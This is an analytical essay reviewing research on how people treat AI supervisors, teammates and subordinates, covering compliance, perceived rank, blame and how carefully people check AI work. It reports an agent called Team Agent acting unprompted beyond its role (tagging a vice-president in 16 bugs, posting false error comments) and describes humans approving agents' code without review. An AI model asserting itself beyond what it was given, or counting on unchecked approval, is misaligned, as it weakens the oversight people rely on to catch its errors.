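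The human had an advantage over the machine as a coach, but not over ChatGPT as a rule setter. One possible reason is that a coach sees what the participant does. Somebody who walks out on a human coach has to disappoint them, whereas somebody who grabs the coins early never meets the stranger who supposedly chose the rule. If so, people should obey human supervisors more than AI supervisors when they care what the supervisor thinks of them.

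### Moral advice and immoral orders

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, tested this idea in six experiments with 1,642 people in total. They studied *evaluation apprehension*, people's worry that others will judge them badly or fail to judge them well. A supervisor's request to do good should cause a lot of this worry, because refusing looks selfish.

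In the first experiment, 180 people imagined being junior employees at a company organising environmental volunteering at weekends. They said how many of the year's 832 available weekend hours they would give. Then they saw an organisation chart with their supervisor above them, either a human called Manager Wang or an algorithm called CSD300, which assessed their performance every day. The supervisor recommended by email that they volunteer for 416 hours, or eight hours every weekend, and they could then revise their offer.

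Xu and colleagues measured compliance by how far people moved from their first offer towards the recommendation. People moved 0.67 of the way when the recommendation came from Manager Wang and 0.34 when it came from the algorithm. The next experiment asked 172 students to imagine a charity walk in which their company would donate one yuan for every thousand steps. People again moved further for the human supervisor (0.64) than for the algorithm (0.45), although the email reminded them that they were free to choose.

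Neither result is strong alone. The first was barely significant (*p* = .047) and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI (*p* = .067). The measure can also produce extreme scores when a person's first offer is close to the recommendation. Someone who first offers 400 hours and then drops to 300 scores (300 − 400)/(416 − 400), or −6.25, and one such person would lower the average of a group of 87 by nearly 0.08. Scores varied almost three times as much under the algorithm as under Manager Wang, so a few people may account for much of the gap. The walking experiment had no such imbalance, though, and people complied less with the AI supervisor throughout the series.

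In another experiment, 250 people imagined leading a sales team and receiving a bonus of 10,000 yuan while a team member faced a family emergency. Their supervisor, either a human manager or an algorithm, recommended giving the team member 5,600 yuan. Participants then rated statements such as "If I perform poorly, Manager Liu will look down on me", with the algorithm's name replacing the manager's when the supervisor was an algorithm. They felt less apprehensive about the algorithm's judgement than the manager's, and this statistically accounted for their lower compliance with the algorithm. Another experiment varied the apprehension itself, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between two ratings.

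The algorithm could do employees just as much practical damage as a human manager could. In the volunteering scenario, it scored them daily, as Manager Wang did, and everything they did counted towards the score. People who ignored it risked damaging their record, but they did not have to imagine it despising them. An AI supervisor with control over appraisals may therefore gain less influence from that power than a human would.

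The explanation overlaps with an older one, that people don't take an AI seriously because they see too little mind in it. An algorithm can look down on someone only if it has a mind of some sort, so the questionnaire partly measured both. Xu and colleagues also measured perceived mind separately, as a rival explanation, because earlier research had used it to explain why people reject discriminatory instructions from AI managers.

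That earlier research comprised four experiments with 1,701 people. In the first, participants played a human-resources officer who had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for a single parent. An AI or human supervisor, who controlled their appraisals and promotions, told them that single parents miss more work than other employees and that the cut should therefore be $4,151. People followed this instruction less when it came from the AI. The same resistance appeared in a later experiment with real incentives.

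People followed both immoral orders and charitable requests less when they came from an AI supervisor than when they came from a human one. The simpler reading is that an AI supervisor has less influence over moral decisions of either kind, since a freer conscience under an AI boss would explain only the drop in compliance with immoral orders. Weaker authority gives some protection to people targeted by a discriminatory rule that an AI passes on, but it also means that a colleague in trouble gets less help when an AI asks staff to provide it.

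These results are limited because most participants were imagining a job, so promising or refusing 416 hours of weekend work had no real consequences for them. The requests also differed from ordinary work instructions, where employees may feel that the boss's judgement of their character matters little. The coins task suggests that being an AI does not reduce compliance when the rule has no moral content and no human boss is available for comparison, but it changes both conditions at once. Researchers could separate them by running the coins task with a rule from a participant's own supervisor, human or AI, who can see when the participant presses the button.

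### Whether human-likeness brings obedience

If people comply less with an AI because they do not fear its judgement, making it seem more human should increase compliance. Xu and colleagues found that people did comply more with an AI supervisor's moral advice when the supervisor had a more human-like design. People with a stronger tendency to see human characteristics in machines also complied more.

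Four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni suggest the opposite, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025). In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more human-like they found the AI, the less they changed their answers. In the second, voice agents gave their views on moral problems, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges. People liked the human-like agent better but followed the robotic one more.

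The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. People who played against the human-like agent became less cooperative over time, while those who played against the robotic agent cooperated at a steady rate. This is evidence about retaliation more than obedience, since neither agent gave instructions. In the fourth experiment, a simulation of a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

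Scott-Sharoni's explanation is automation bias, here the tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. An agent that chats like a friend may lose that advantage. This makes good sense for trivia, because people want the correct answer and gain nothing by pleasing the machine. In the rough inequality for switching to a robot's answer, human-likeness would lower *q*, the machine's perceived chance of being right. In the AI-supervisor experiments, it would instead raise *R*, the expected benefit of pleasing the machine.

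The robotic agent did better on the restaurant bill, which is a moral question, so human-likeness does not simply help with moral questions and hurt with factual ones. The agent's position may matter more. Xu and colleagues placed their AI above the participants and had it assess them, so participants had a judgement to fear. The voice agent had no power over anybody, as far as Georgia Tech's account shows. People can become anxious about the opinion of a supervisor that seems human, but they may just see a human-like adviser as no less fallible than anybody else.

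Differences in method could also explain the conflict. The people with AI supervisors read about them and imagined the rest, while Scott-Sharoni's participants interacted with an agent. It is perhaps easier to imagine being judged by a human-like algorithm than to feel judged by a synthetic voice talking about a restaurant bill. Georgia Tech gives no sample sizes, and the trivia result rests on participants' own ratings of human-likeness. People inclined to trust their own knowledge may also have been the ones who saw the AI as just another participant in the conversation.

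In the coaching experiments, a humanoid Nao robot did little better or worse than a disguised vacuum cleaner. In the aircraft game, the teammates with faces were also the only ones that spoke, so the effects of face and speech cannot be separated. Neither result settles whether people comply more with a machine that seems human, and I would not advise an employer to add a face to its scheduling software, or remove one, on this evidence. A useful experiment would vary whether the machine can appraise the participant and whether it seems human, and keep the request the same in all four conditions.

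### The AI manager at Andon Market

Few people have worked under an AI that hires staff and writes their rules. The staff of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, are among them. In April 2026 the research startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, a budget of $100,000 and the task of opening the shop and hiring its staff. On 14 August the company announced that Luna had fired one of them. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human before.

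Luna had written an employee handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and said repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna took no action for weeks because the handbook was no longer in its working memory. Andon Labs then told it to do "a deep memory search" and to consider whether the employee was the right fit.

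Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting from a human manager, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the legal employer. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's assurance that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now."

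The dismissal is therefore weak evidence that a machine can exercise a boss's authority. Andon Labs had the formal authority, and because it knew about both the lateness and the forgotten rule, it had most of the real authority too. Luna has more control over routine matters. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own voice, describes changes to staff schedules that no human approved beforehand. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this division, since the people with the right to overrule Luna have little reason to learn about every shift.

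The staff do not seem to have found their supervisor intimidating. One told Pirate Wires, in *the first human fired by ai* (2026), that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal did not unsettle him either, and he worried more about Luna's failure to make the shop profitable. According to LobsterBlog's summary of findings from Andon Labs, Luna and a similar agent that manages a café in Stockholm approved every request for time off, including seven at less than 48 hours' notice that left the store closed.

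This looks like the behaviour Xu and colleagues' experiments would predict from employees who do not fear an AI's judgement. But employees might have been just as late under a human manager who approved every request and lost the handbook. Reports also differ on how lenient Luna was. LobsterBlog reports that the two agents forgave 27 late arrivals without a warning, while The Next Web says that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training.

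The leniency may also be specific to the software. Andon Labs replayed the case with other AI models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. In the article that The Star carried, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson warned that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly. An AI manager that enforced its own handbook from the first week would better test whether people obey one.

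Luna had much firmer control over payments, which did not depend on anyone's respect for it. Luna was offline when two visitors tried to buy something in June. The Next Web reports that the employee in the shop could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised them to. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email.

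## Standing that people infer from competence and initiative

Luna's staff knew that it was their manager, but one of them felt, judging by its conduct, that it was barely present. Conversely, if an AI with no title keeps giving the right answer in a team chat before anyone asks, its colleagues may come to treat it as the one in charge.

People can infer an AI teammate's standing from at least three cues. Competence is how often the AI is right, initiative is how often it speaks or acts before anyone asks, and autonomy is how much it decides without approval. Initiative and autonomy are easy to confuse. An assistant that constantly makes suggestions shows a lot of initiative but has no autonomy if a person must approve each one.

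Human groups also give rank to people without titles. In *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams*, Rennie, Prieur and Platt distinguish leaders appointed by an organisation from those who emerge as a group interacts. One cue is how much someone talks. Silicon Canals describes a 2025 study led by Andrew Loignon, in which 38 teams with more than 190 members in total completed a simulated Mount Everest exercise. The more people spoke, the more their teammates saw them as leaders. Talking is a visible sign that someone intends to influence the group. If the same rule applied to machines, people would rank a talkative AI above a quiet one even when the talkative one gave poor advice.

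### An AI that interrupts a meeting

The experiment in *The New Social Image* tested competence and initiative together. Fifty people watched four videos of an office meeting in which a team lead and three team members discussed customer feedback and holiday plans. An AI called TAI sat on the table in front of the lead and took part in the discussion. TAI was a Bluetooth speaker in a clay pot covered with crepe paper, and the researchers triggered its recorded lines by hand. Participants learned that the organisation had introduced TAI to manage administrative and project tasks, but not whether it ranked above or below anyone.

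Half of the participants were supervisors in real life and answered as the team lead. The other half reported to a supervisor and answered as team members. Everyone saw all four videos, in random order. In two, TAI spoke when the lead called on it, and in the other two it interjected. Its advice was either sound or poor. For example, when the lead asked how to collect everyone's holiday plans, the competent TAI suggested marking them in digital calendars, where overlaps would show up at once. The incompetent TAI suggested that everyone email the lead.

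After each video, participants rated how much TAI seemed like a superior, a subordinate and a teammate, each on a scale from one to seven. The table shows the ratings averaged across the two groups.

| TAI's behaviour | Superior | Subordinate | Teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice, waits to be asked | 1.66 | 4.96 | 3.88 |
| Poor advice, breaks in | 1.82 | 5.26 | 3.06 |
| Good advice, waits to be asked | 2.40 | 4.28 | 4.92 |
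| Good advice, breaks in | 4.84 | 2.80 | 2.94 |

Interrupting made TAI seem much more like a superior when its advice was good (by 2.44 points) but made little difference when its advice was poor (0.16 points). This interaction between initiative and advice quality was highly significant (*p* < .001). Competence without initiative raised perceived superiority by only 0.74 points, but it made TAI seem more like a teammate.

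Participants' comments fit the ratings. One compared the TAI that kept interrupting with bad ideas to "a brand-new staff member". Another wrote of the version that interrupted with good ideas that "there was no way I could say anything different". Superiority ratings for that version varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 2.12 points, so a fair number of people did not see it as a boss at all.

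Part of the interaction may come from the scripts. Participants rated how proactive TAI was, and the reported tests imply a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations between the two versions with good advice, but only 0.4 between the two with poor advice. The difference was probably smaller with poor advice because even the incompetent TAI that waited its turn contradicted the lead and insisted on a long feedback form. Initiative therefore had less chance to matter when the advice was poor. But the scripts are unlikely to explain the whole interaction, since the effect of initiative on perceived superiority was about fifteen times smaller with poor advice than with good advice.

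The lead's reactions are a bigger complication. He agreed with the competent TAI when it broke in, saying he had been about to say the same thing, but he corrected the incompetent one. Participants may therefore have inferred TAI's rank from the lead's deference rather than from the quality of its advice. A video in which the lead happily adopts bad suggestions would help separate the two. If deference is the cue, acceptance would be a cause of perceived rank as well as a result, and one employee who accepts everything an AI proposes could lead everyone else in the room to see it as senior.

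TAI showed initiative in an unusually rude way, by cutting people off mid-sentence, but an AI can speak unprompted without interrupting. *Out of sync* (2026) describes two AI teammates that intervened unprompted in student groups over five weeks. One challenged an emerging consensus with "what if" questions, while the other invited silent members to contribute. I expect such invitations to raise an agent's rank less than TAI's interruptions did, because they give speaking time to others.

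TAI's interruptions raised perceived superiority more among participants who answered as the team lead than among those who answered as team members. Averaged over good and poor advice, the increases were 1.74 and 0.86 points (*p* = .045 for the difference). The researchers also calculated an index, from 1 to 125, of how motivating the lead's job seemed. Among participants who answered as the lead, it averaged 50 when the competent TAI waited and 22 when it interrupted. One participant described the lead in the latter video as "TAI's assistant".

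None of this shows whether people would follow TAI's advice, because the researchers did not ask participants to accept or reject any. A person who sees TAI as a superior might defer to it, or might resist, as the volunteers did when Pepper was in charge.

### Initiative before trust

*Working with Agentic `Teammates'* describes Team Agent, which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It could file bugs, schedule meetings, comment on documents and message people without being asked. Users had to decide for themselves where it belonged on their teams. In June and July 2026, researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

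Some users had come to see Team Agent as more junior, calling it a "failing apprentice", a "talkative intern" or a new hire. Participants gave roughly the same rank to the TAI that interrupted with poor advice. Team Agent had treated old drafts as current, filled documents with comments about false errors, and tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. One user complained that it "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space", and added that initiative might be more acceptable if the agent had earned it.

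Another user explained that junior employees earn standing by doing easy tasks well, after which the team gives them more freedom. One team treated Team Agent this way, limiting it to low-stakes work in an internal chat where people could correct its mistakes. Starting with easy tasks matters because a bad start can be hard to undo. One user who learned early not to trust the agent began to ignore it, and so would have missed any later improvement.

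Competence is also harder to judge in an AI than in a person. One interviewee pointed out that agents can be excellent at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong, whereas people seldom combine such extremes. When a person solves a hard problem, colleagues can reasonably guess that the person will handle an easier one. The same guess about an AI may be badly wrong. One brilliant result can therefore give an AI more standing than it deserves, and one silly comment can lower its standing in a field where it is reliable.

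Low rank did not always mean that people wanted the agent to keep quiet. One interviewee wanted it to challenge people as a good programme manager would, and another was glad that it had told them when their work drifted from the team's plan. (The researchers deliberately chose people with both positive and negative attitudes, so the interviews cannot show how common either view is.)

An AI may also be useful without gaining much standing. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Indra Widi Tamtama, I-Hsuan and colleagues (2026) ran ten design workshops with 30 participants in total, using GPT-4-based chatbots as facilitators and as ordinary members. Participants found collaboration more efficient with the chatbots but trusted the humans more, even though the chatbots that served as facilitators had plenty of opportunity to show initiative by guiding the discussion.

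### Two paths from autonomy to performance

An AI agent's autonomy could both help and harm a team by changing the agent's standing. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined this in a field experiment on code development that covered 160 team-weeks, reported in *From Passive Tools to Autonomous Teammates*. They compared modes that gave the agent different amounts of autonomy, modelled the teams' performance and analysed logs of their interactions with the agent.

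An agent's ability to carry out tasks can help a team by increasing the agent's expert power. An agent that only answers questions shows its skill only to the people who ask. If it can take on a task, write the code and test it, the whole team sees the finished work. When the work is good, people come to regard the agent as knowledgeable and make more use of its expertise, which improves the team's performance.

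The same independence can also do harm by raising the agent's social status, because people hesitate to question a teammate who seems important. Wang and colleagues report that higher status led to blind compliance and less engagement from the humans. In a software team, somebody might approve a change without reading it properly, which would let mistakes through and deprive the team of ideas that person would otherwise have contributed.

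Deference to expertise and deference to status are easy to confuse in practice, because in both cases people go along with the agent. The difference should show when the agent gives advice outside its field. A programmer who defers to the agent because it knows databases has no reason to follow its advice about what customers want, but one who defers to its status might. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the human keeps formal authority over the code but no longer knows enough to exercise it, so the agent gains real authority.

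Wang and colleagues call the result a "negative masking effect", because the harm hides part of the benefit. With two paths, the formula that split the effect of the word "teammate" becomes

total effect = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *c′*,

where the first product is the path through expert power, the second is the path through social status, and *c′* is again the remainder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert path adds 0.30 to performance, the status path takes away 0.20 and *c′* is zero. The total is only 0.10. A company that looked at the total alone might conclude that autonomy hardly matters, although it could triple the gain if it prevented the blind compliance at no cost.

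Wang and colleagues recommend preventing this by having a human keep the final say at a fixed point in the workflow. This gives the human formal authority, but someone who already defers to the agent can still approve its work blindly. A better safeguard might require the reviewer to show that they understand the change, such as by explaining it or writing a test it could fail.

The account is plausible, but a short conference paper leaves much of it unproven. The figure of 160 team-weeks could mean 40 teams observed for four weeks or ten teams for sixteen. With ten teams, one or two unusually passive teams could explain much of the effect attributed to status. The mixed-effects model that Wang and colleagues used adjusts for the similarity between weeks from the same team, but it cannot make up for having few teams. The published abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size,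 so a manager cannot tell from it whether the harm is trivial or nearly cancels the benefit.

The abstract also omits how the teams came to have their level of autonomy. If they chose it themselves, those that gave the agent more freedom may have differed from the others from the start. A survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that this is a serious possibility, because the autonomy developers granted coding agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Even so, developers were more likely to grant high autonomy in testing (53 per cent) than in planning (34 per cent). A trusting developer might both grant an agent high autonomy and skip the review, even if the agent's status had no effect.

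Randomly assigning autonomy would solve that problem, but the two paths would still be hard to separate because an agent's perceived expertise and status probably rise together when it does something impressive. Success may also come first, with the team giving the agent more standing after a good week. Measuring the agent's standing before each week's work and performance afterward would at least establish the order.

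People may accept an AI agent's work without checking it for reasons other than its status. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) analysed 6,819 code changes that agents had written and developers had accepted. Peripheral developers, those outside a project's core group, tended to merge changes even when verification was incomplete, while core developers engaged more deeply in reviews. The peripheral developers may have looked up to the agents, but they may equally have lacked the experience or time to check. Researchers would need to ask them what they thought of the agents to know whether perceived rank affected their decisions.

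### AI subordinates and their leaders

Human leaders who also want obedience give an AI subordinate less credit for competence. *Should I Rely on You or the AI?* (Chung and Yang, 2026) reports the results of the block-moving experiment that Purdue University announced, in which each leader had one human and two AI subordinates. Some agents had high ability and high integrity, some lacked ability, and some were able but lacked integrity. In research on trust, integrity usually means keeping to principles that the other person accepts, such as honesty.

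Leaders generally preferred the human, and their trust in the human stayed stable. Their trust in the agents fell significantly when the agents lacked either ability or integrity, and a lack of integrity had the larger effect. The leaders' explanations suggest that they gave humans some trust from the start because they considered humans adaptable, but judged agents mainly by their efficiency and obedience.

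If so, initiative is riskier for an AI subordinate than for a human one. A subordinate who departs from an instruction because the situation has changed may seem adaptable if human but disobedient if an AI. This is an inference from what the leaders said, since the experiment did not vary initiative. The greater sensitivity to integrity also depends on how severe the two faults were. An occasional slip is milder than openly betraying the team, and a different pair of faults could reverse the order.

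No agent in the experiment lacked both ability and integrity, so the results cannot show whether ability makes low integrity worse. It might, because a capable agent that cannot be trusted can do more damage. With TAI, initiative had very different effects depending on competence, so the effects of ability and integrity may not simply add up either.

Agents in the same team can also affect each other's standing. In another experiment, *System-Wide Trust (SWT) Versus Component-Specific Trust (CST)* (Chung and Yang, 2026) found that people varied a good deal in how they judged several agents together. Assimilation, in which trust in one agent pulls trust in another towards it, was more common than contrast, in which a bad agent makes a good one look better. A reliable agent may therefore lose standing when it is teamed with an unreliable one, and the unreliable one may gain standing.

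Leaders may like an AI's judgement but still not accept it as a leader. *AI Leadership* (2025) reports two online experiments, with 304 and 301 people, comparing AI with human leadership. Leaders preferred AI-generated decisions when they did not know the source, but favoured human leaders once they did. In terms of the inequality used for Pepper, knowing the source may have made giving way harder to accept without changing the quality of the decision. This need not have been prejudice, because somebody has to answer for a leadership decision and live with its consequences, and it is reasonable to want a person to do that.

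That research concerns AI as a leader. *Leader Reaction Mechanisms to Employee-Generative AI Suggestions* (Han, Ma and Zong, 2025) proposes five studies on whether leaders prefer an AI's advice to an employee's, but reports no data. It starts from social comparison theory, which holds that people judge themselves by comparison with others. An employee's advice that is better than the leader's own idea may imply that the leader is incompetent, so the leader may reject it to protect their self-esteem. The paper cites research suggesting that leaders who compare themselves with others a great deal may prefer advice from generative AI because it avoids conflict with people.

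The experiment with TAI suggests a limit to that advantage. People who answered as the lead felt more positive when TAI was competent, and some described it as supportive. Those who answered as team members felt less positive, and one thought that the lead had few ideas of his own and "therefore needs to consult TAI". Leaders may find an AI's good advice easy to accept in a private chat but embarrassing in front of subordinates. An experiment could give leaders the same advice from either an employee or an AI, in private or in front of their team, and measure how much they change their decision. If the AI's advantage disappears in front of the team, leaders are protecting their rank in the eyes of others. If the AI's advice changes their decision less than the employee's even in private, they probably doubt the advice or its source.

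### Why title and skill need separate tests

A title can make people expect skill, and skill can make them infer rank, so an experiment that varies only one cannot show which one people respond to. Gall and Stanton gave their teammates different stars but the same error rate, and as they played, some players began to base their trust on performance instead of stars. In the other experiment, TAI's skill varied and it had no title. Neither experiment can show what happens when a machine's title is too high or too low for its skill.

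*Expert Power Dynamics in Human–Robot Team Decision-Making* (2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 7 May, describes a planned experiment on expertise with pairs of military cadets. The cadets imagine that they are stranded in a desert. Each cadet ranks a list of items by survival value, and the pair then agrees on a joint ranking. During the discussion, a designated expert, either a human or a robot, recommends which items to put first and explains why. The pair meets the expert in person or in virtual reality. A human operates the robot from a script so that both experts give comparable advice.

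The researchers do not seem to have published any results by early December 2026, and the abstract refers to the findings only in the future tense.

Survival experts have produced a standard ranking, so researchers will be able to tell whether the cadets improved their answers when they changed their minds. But "expert" is also a kind of title. If the cadets follow the robot, they may be responding to the title, to the robot's explanations or to both. The design varies the kind of expert and the setting, so it is better suited to comparing robots with humans than to separating a reputation for expertise from demonstrated skill.

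To separate them, an experimenter could introduce the same AI as a superior or a subordinate and, independently, make its advice more or less accurate. The results would fit an equation such as

acceptance = *β*₀ + *β*₁*T* + *β*₂*S* + *β*₃*TS*,

where *T* is 1 for the superior title and 0 for the subordinate one, and *S* is 1 for accurate advice and 0 for inaccurate advice. The title changes acceptance by *β*₁ when the advice is inaccurate and by *β*₁ + *β*₃ when it is accurate. Three explanations from the earlier experiments would then make different predictions.

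| Explanation | Effect of the higher title with inaccurate advice | With accurate advice |
|---|---|---|
| The title is a clue to skill | Higher acceptance at first, then little difference | Higher acceptance at first, then little difference |
| People resent a machine above them | Lower acceptance from the start | Lower acceptance from the start |
| People expect more of a superior | Lower acceptance once they see mistakes | Little or no loss |

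To notice the difference in skill, participants would need to see enough recommendations and learn soon enough whether each was right. Over 20 recommendations, an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time makes one mistake on average, while one that is right 70 per cent makes six. The experimenter should also ask participants how skilled and how senior they think the AI is, both before the first recommendation and after the last. If the seniority ratings rise with accuracy but don't change with the AI's title, a company that wants to lower its software's perceived rank will not achieve much by renaming it an assistant.

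The AI would have to show the same initiative in all four groups, because if it interrupted people, they could stop seeing it as low-ranking within minutes, despite its modest title. Researchers could then vary its initiative in a further experiment, along with how prominent the interface makes it. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of prominence in group discussions.

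## How rank moves responsibility, and with it the checking

A developer who merges an agent's code without reading it properly may be deferring to the agent's status. He may also feel that the code is the agent's work and that any bug would be the agent's fault. In that case, the agent's position has lowered his *sense of responsibility*, the feeling that the result is his own doing and that he will have to answer for it, so he checks the code less.

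Most experiments cover only one of these two steps. Some vary a machine's rank and ask people who was responsible for the result, while others measure how carefully people check a machine's work without varying its rank.

### Who gets the blame

When people judge other humans, they tend to hold those of higher rank more responsible. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) argued that social roles affect moral responsibility alongside more familiar factors, such as what a person intended and whether they could have acted otherwise. In *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility*, Willemsen, Newen and colleagues (2023) examined how people in China, Germany, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States judged two agents who make a decision together. In all five countries, people blamed the higher-ranking agent more and saw that agent as more of a cause of what happened. The size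 of the difference depended on how each culture conceives of hierarchies.

The researchers link the effect to duties of care, which usually grow with rank. A ship's captain, for example, has to look after the crew in a way that a deckhand does not. A robot supervisor has no enforceable duty of this kind, but its title may still lead people to expect one. That would help explain why students in the parts depot blamed a robot supervisor more than a robot peer.

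Unlike an outside observer, someone who shared in the failure can protect their self-esteem by blaming the captain. This is an example of the *self-serving bias*, the tendency to credit successes to oneself and blame failures on something else. A high-ranking machine is convenient to blame for the same reason.

In *Effect of relative status on responsibility attributions in human–robot collaboration*, Lei and Rau (2021) had 54 students select product posters with Nao, the small humanoid robot that also served as a coach in the radar experiment. Nao was the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate. Afterwards, the students divided causal responsibility for the pair's success or failure between themselves and the robot.

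Students who worked with a robot took credit for success whatever its rank. They also took the blame for failure when the robot was a peer or subordinate, but blamed the robot when it was their supervisor. The higher the robot's status, the less responsible they felt for the pair's performance, and this weaker sense of responsibility statistically explained why they attributed more of the outcome to the robot.

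These findings can both be true, though they seem to conflict because someone who feels less responsible should claim less credit as well as less blame. Suppose, using invented numbers, that students with a robot peer assign themselves 65 per cent of a success and 55 per cent of a failure, and that a supervisor lowers both figures by ten points. They now claim most of the credit, at 55 per cent, and pass on most of the blame, keeping 45 per cent. A uniform drop in felt responsibility can therefore look like a new bias in the student's own favour.

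In the parts depot, by contrast, the robot's label hardly affected how responsible students felt. The tasks may explain the difference. A student who reads out a list and fetches each part can see what they contributed, whereas choosing a poster is a matter of judgement, so a supervisor could plausibly have the last word. The difference could also be due to chance. Lei and Rau had about 18 students for each rank, enough to reliably detect only differences of roughly one standard deviation, and significant effects in samples that small are often overestimates.

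In cars, rank also seems to matter more for failures than for successes. In *Effect of anthropomorphic design and hierarchical status on balancing self-serving bias*, Wu, Li and Yuen looked for intelligent vehicle designs that would make users hold themselves more accountable. A human-like system did so for both successes and failures, while the system's hierarchical status mainly affected accountability for failures. The result for human-like systems fits poorly with the idea that a human-like machine attracts blame because it seems to have a mind of its own. It is closer to what Gall and Stanton found in their hard missions, where players blamed the human-like subordinate less than the machine-like one.

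### Power distance

Lei and Rau found that the link between the robot's status and the division of responsibility was stronger in students with a high power distance orientation. This seems to fit deference to a machine with a senior title better than resentment of it. Someone who resented the robot would presumably blame it for failures and deny it credit for successes, but the students held it more responsible for outcomes in general as its status rose. The result needs replication, however, because it depends on differences between individuals within each rank, and there were few students at each rank.

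Culture may also matter, since Wu and colleagues found that the effect of a vehicle's status on accountability differed between ethnic groups. But ethnicity and nationality don't measure power distance. Two people from the same country can disagree about whether employees should contradict their managers, so an employer who wanted to know their views would do better to ask them.

There is less evidence that power distance changes *trust* in automation. Gall and Stanton measured the orientation but left it out of their analysis of acceptance. Lei and Rau's result is about responsibility, which a person can hand over without trusting whoever takes it. An employee may carry out a decision they think is foolish and hold the boss responsible for the consequences. If people with a high power distance orientation treat machines the same way, they could follow a bad recommendation from an AI superior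 without believing in it, and a questionnaire about trust would not reveal the risk.

### More responsibility beside an AI than beside a human

Having an AI teammate does not always reduce people's sense of responsibility. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that made a harmful mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. The team paired a human with either another human or an AI, and nothing in the story indicated who was at fault.

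In the first study, people who imagined being on the team rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 when working with an AI and 40.8 when working with a human. In the other three studies, participants also assigned more responsibility to the person working with an AI, by 9 to 14 points, whether they were judging themselves or someone else on the team.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People blame an employee less for following orders than for acting independently. They see an AI as confined by its instructions and guardrails, so they see the human as the one who could have decided otherwise. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for the effect, but the tendency to see less of a mind in the AI did not.

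This is compatible with the poster experiment, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human teammate, while Lei and Rau compared the same robot in two ranks. Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation also predicts an effect of rank. A supervisor has more discretion than a subordinate, so promoting a machine should make it seem more autonomous and move responsibility back towards it. The loan studies did not test this, gave participants no work to check, and were not preregistered.

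### From responsibility to checking

A person who feels less responsible has less reason to look for errors. Further checking is worth a manager's while if

*sfL* > *k*,

where *L* is what an undetected error would cost, *f* is the chance that the check finds one, *s* is the share of the loss that she expects to fall on her, and *k* is what the check costs her in time and effort. Suppose an error would cost $1,000, a check has a one-in-ten chance of finding one, and it takes $45 worth of her time. If she expects to bear half of the loss, the check is worth $50 to her and she does it. If her share drops to 40 per cent, it is worth $40 and she signs without looking.

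A small change in felt responsibility can therefore stop a manager near the threshold from checking at all, but make no difference to one far from it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a more elaborate model of a rational worker, in which tiny differences in how well workers can verify an AI's output similarly lead to sharply different behaviour. Some workers in the model delegate too much and check too little, even though the AI makes the task more likely to succeed.

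Rank could also reduce checking through *f*. A manager who takes a machine's position as a sign of skill expects to find fewer errors, so she may stop looking even if she feels as responsible as ever. Less checking is therefore weak evidence that she feels less responsible.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a team than alone. The 42 students in the analysis searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the board they uncovered. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that Panda, an industrial robot arm, had supposedly inspected and marked first.

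Panda marked every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed five in the last 80. Students who worked with it found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and said they had tried hard, so a company that monitored its inspectors by their activity would not have noticed the difference. Cymek and colleagues infer that the students working with Panda kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed.

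A lower sense of responsibility could explain this, but so could a sensible estimate of *f*. By the last block, Panda's partners had looked at 240 pictures without finding a defect that it had missed. The students who worked alone had found defects in about a quarter of the pictures, which kept them in practice. Research on human inspectors also suggests that a partner's reliability matters. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier experiments found no loafing beside a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner could make people work harder.

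Panda had no rank over the students. To test whether rank affects checking, an experimenter has to vary a machine's rank, ask people who is accountable, and count the errors they find.

### An AI employee called ALEX-3

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did all three in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They were interested in "AI employees", meaning AI agents that an organisation has given a standardised role. Their invented example is Heath Ledger, an agent in charge of accounts payable. It has a job title, a place on the finance team's chart and a monthly performance review. It matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos, but a human manager has to sign before any money leaves the company.

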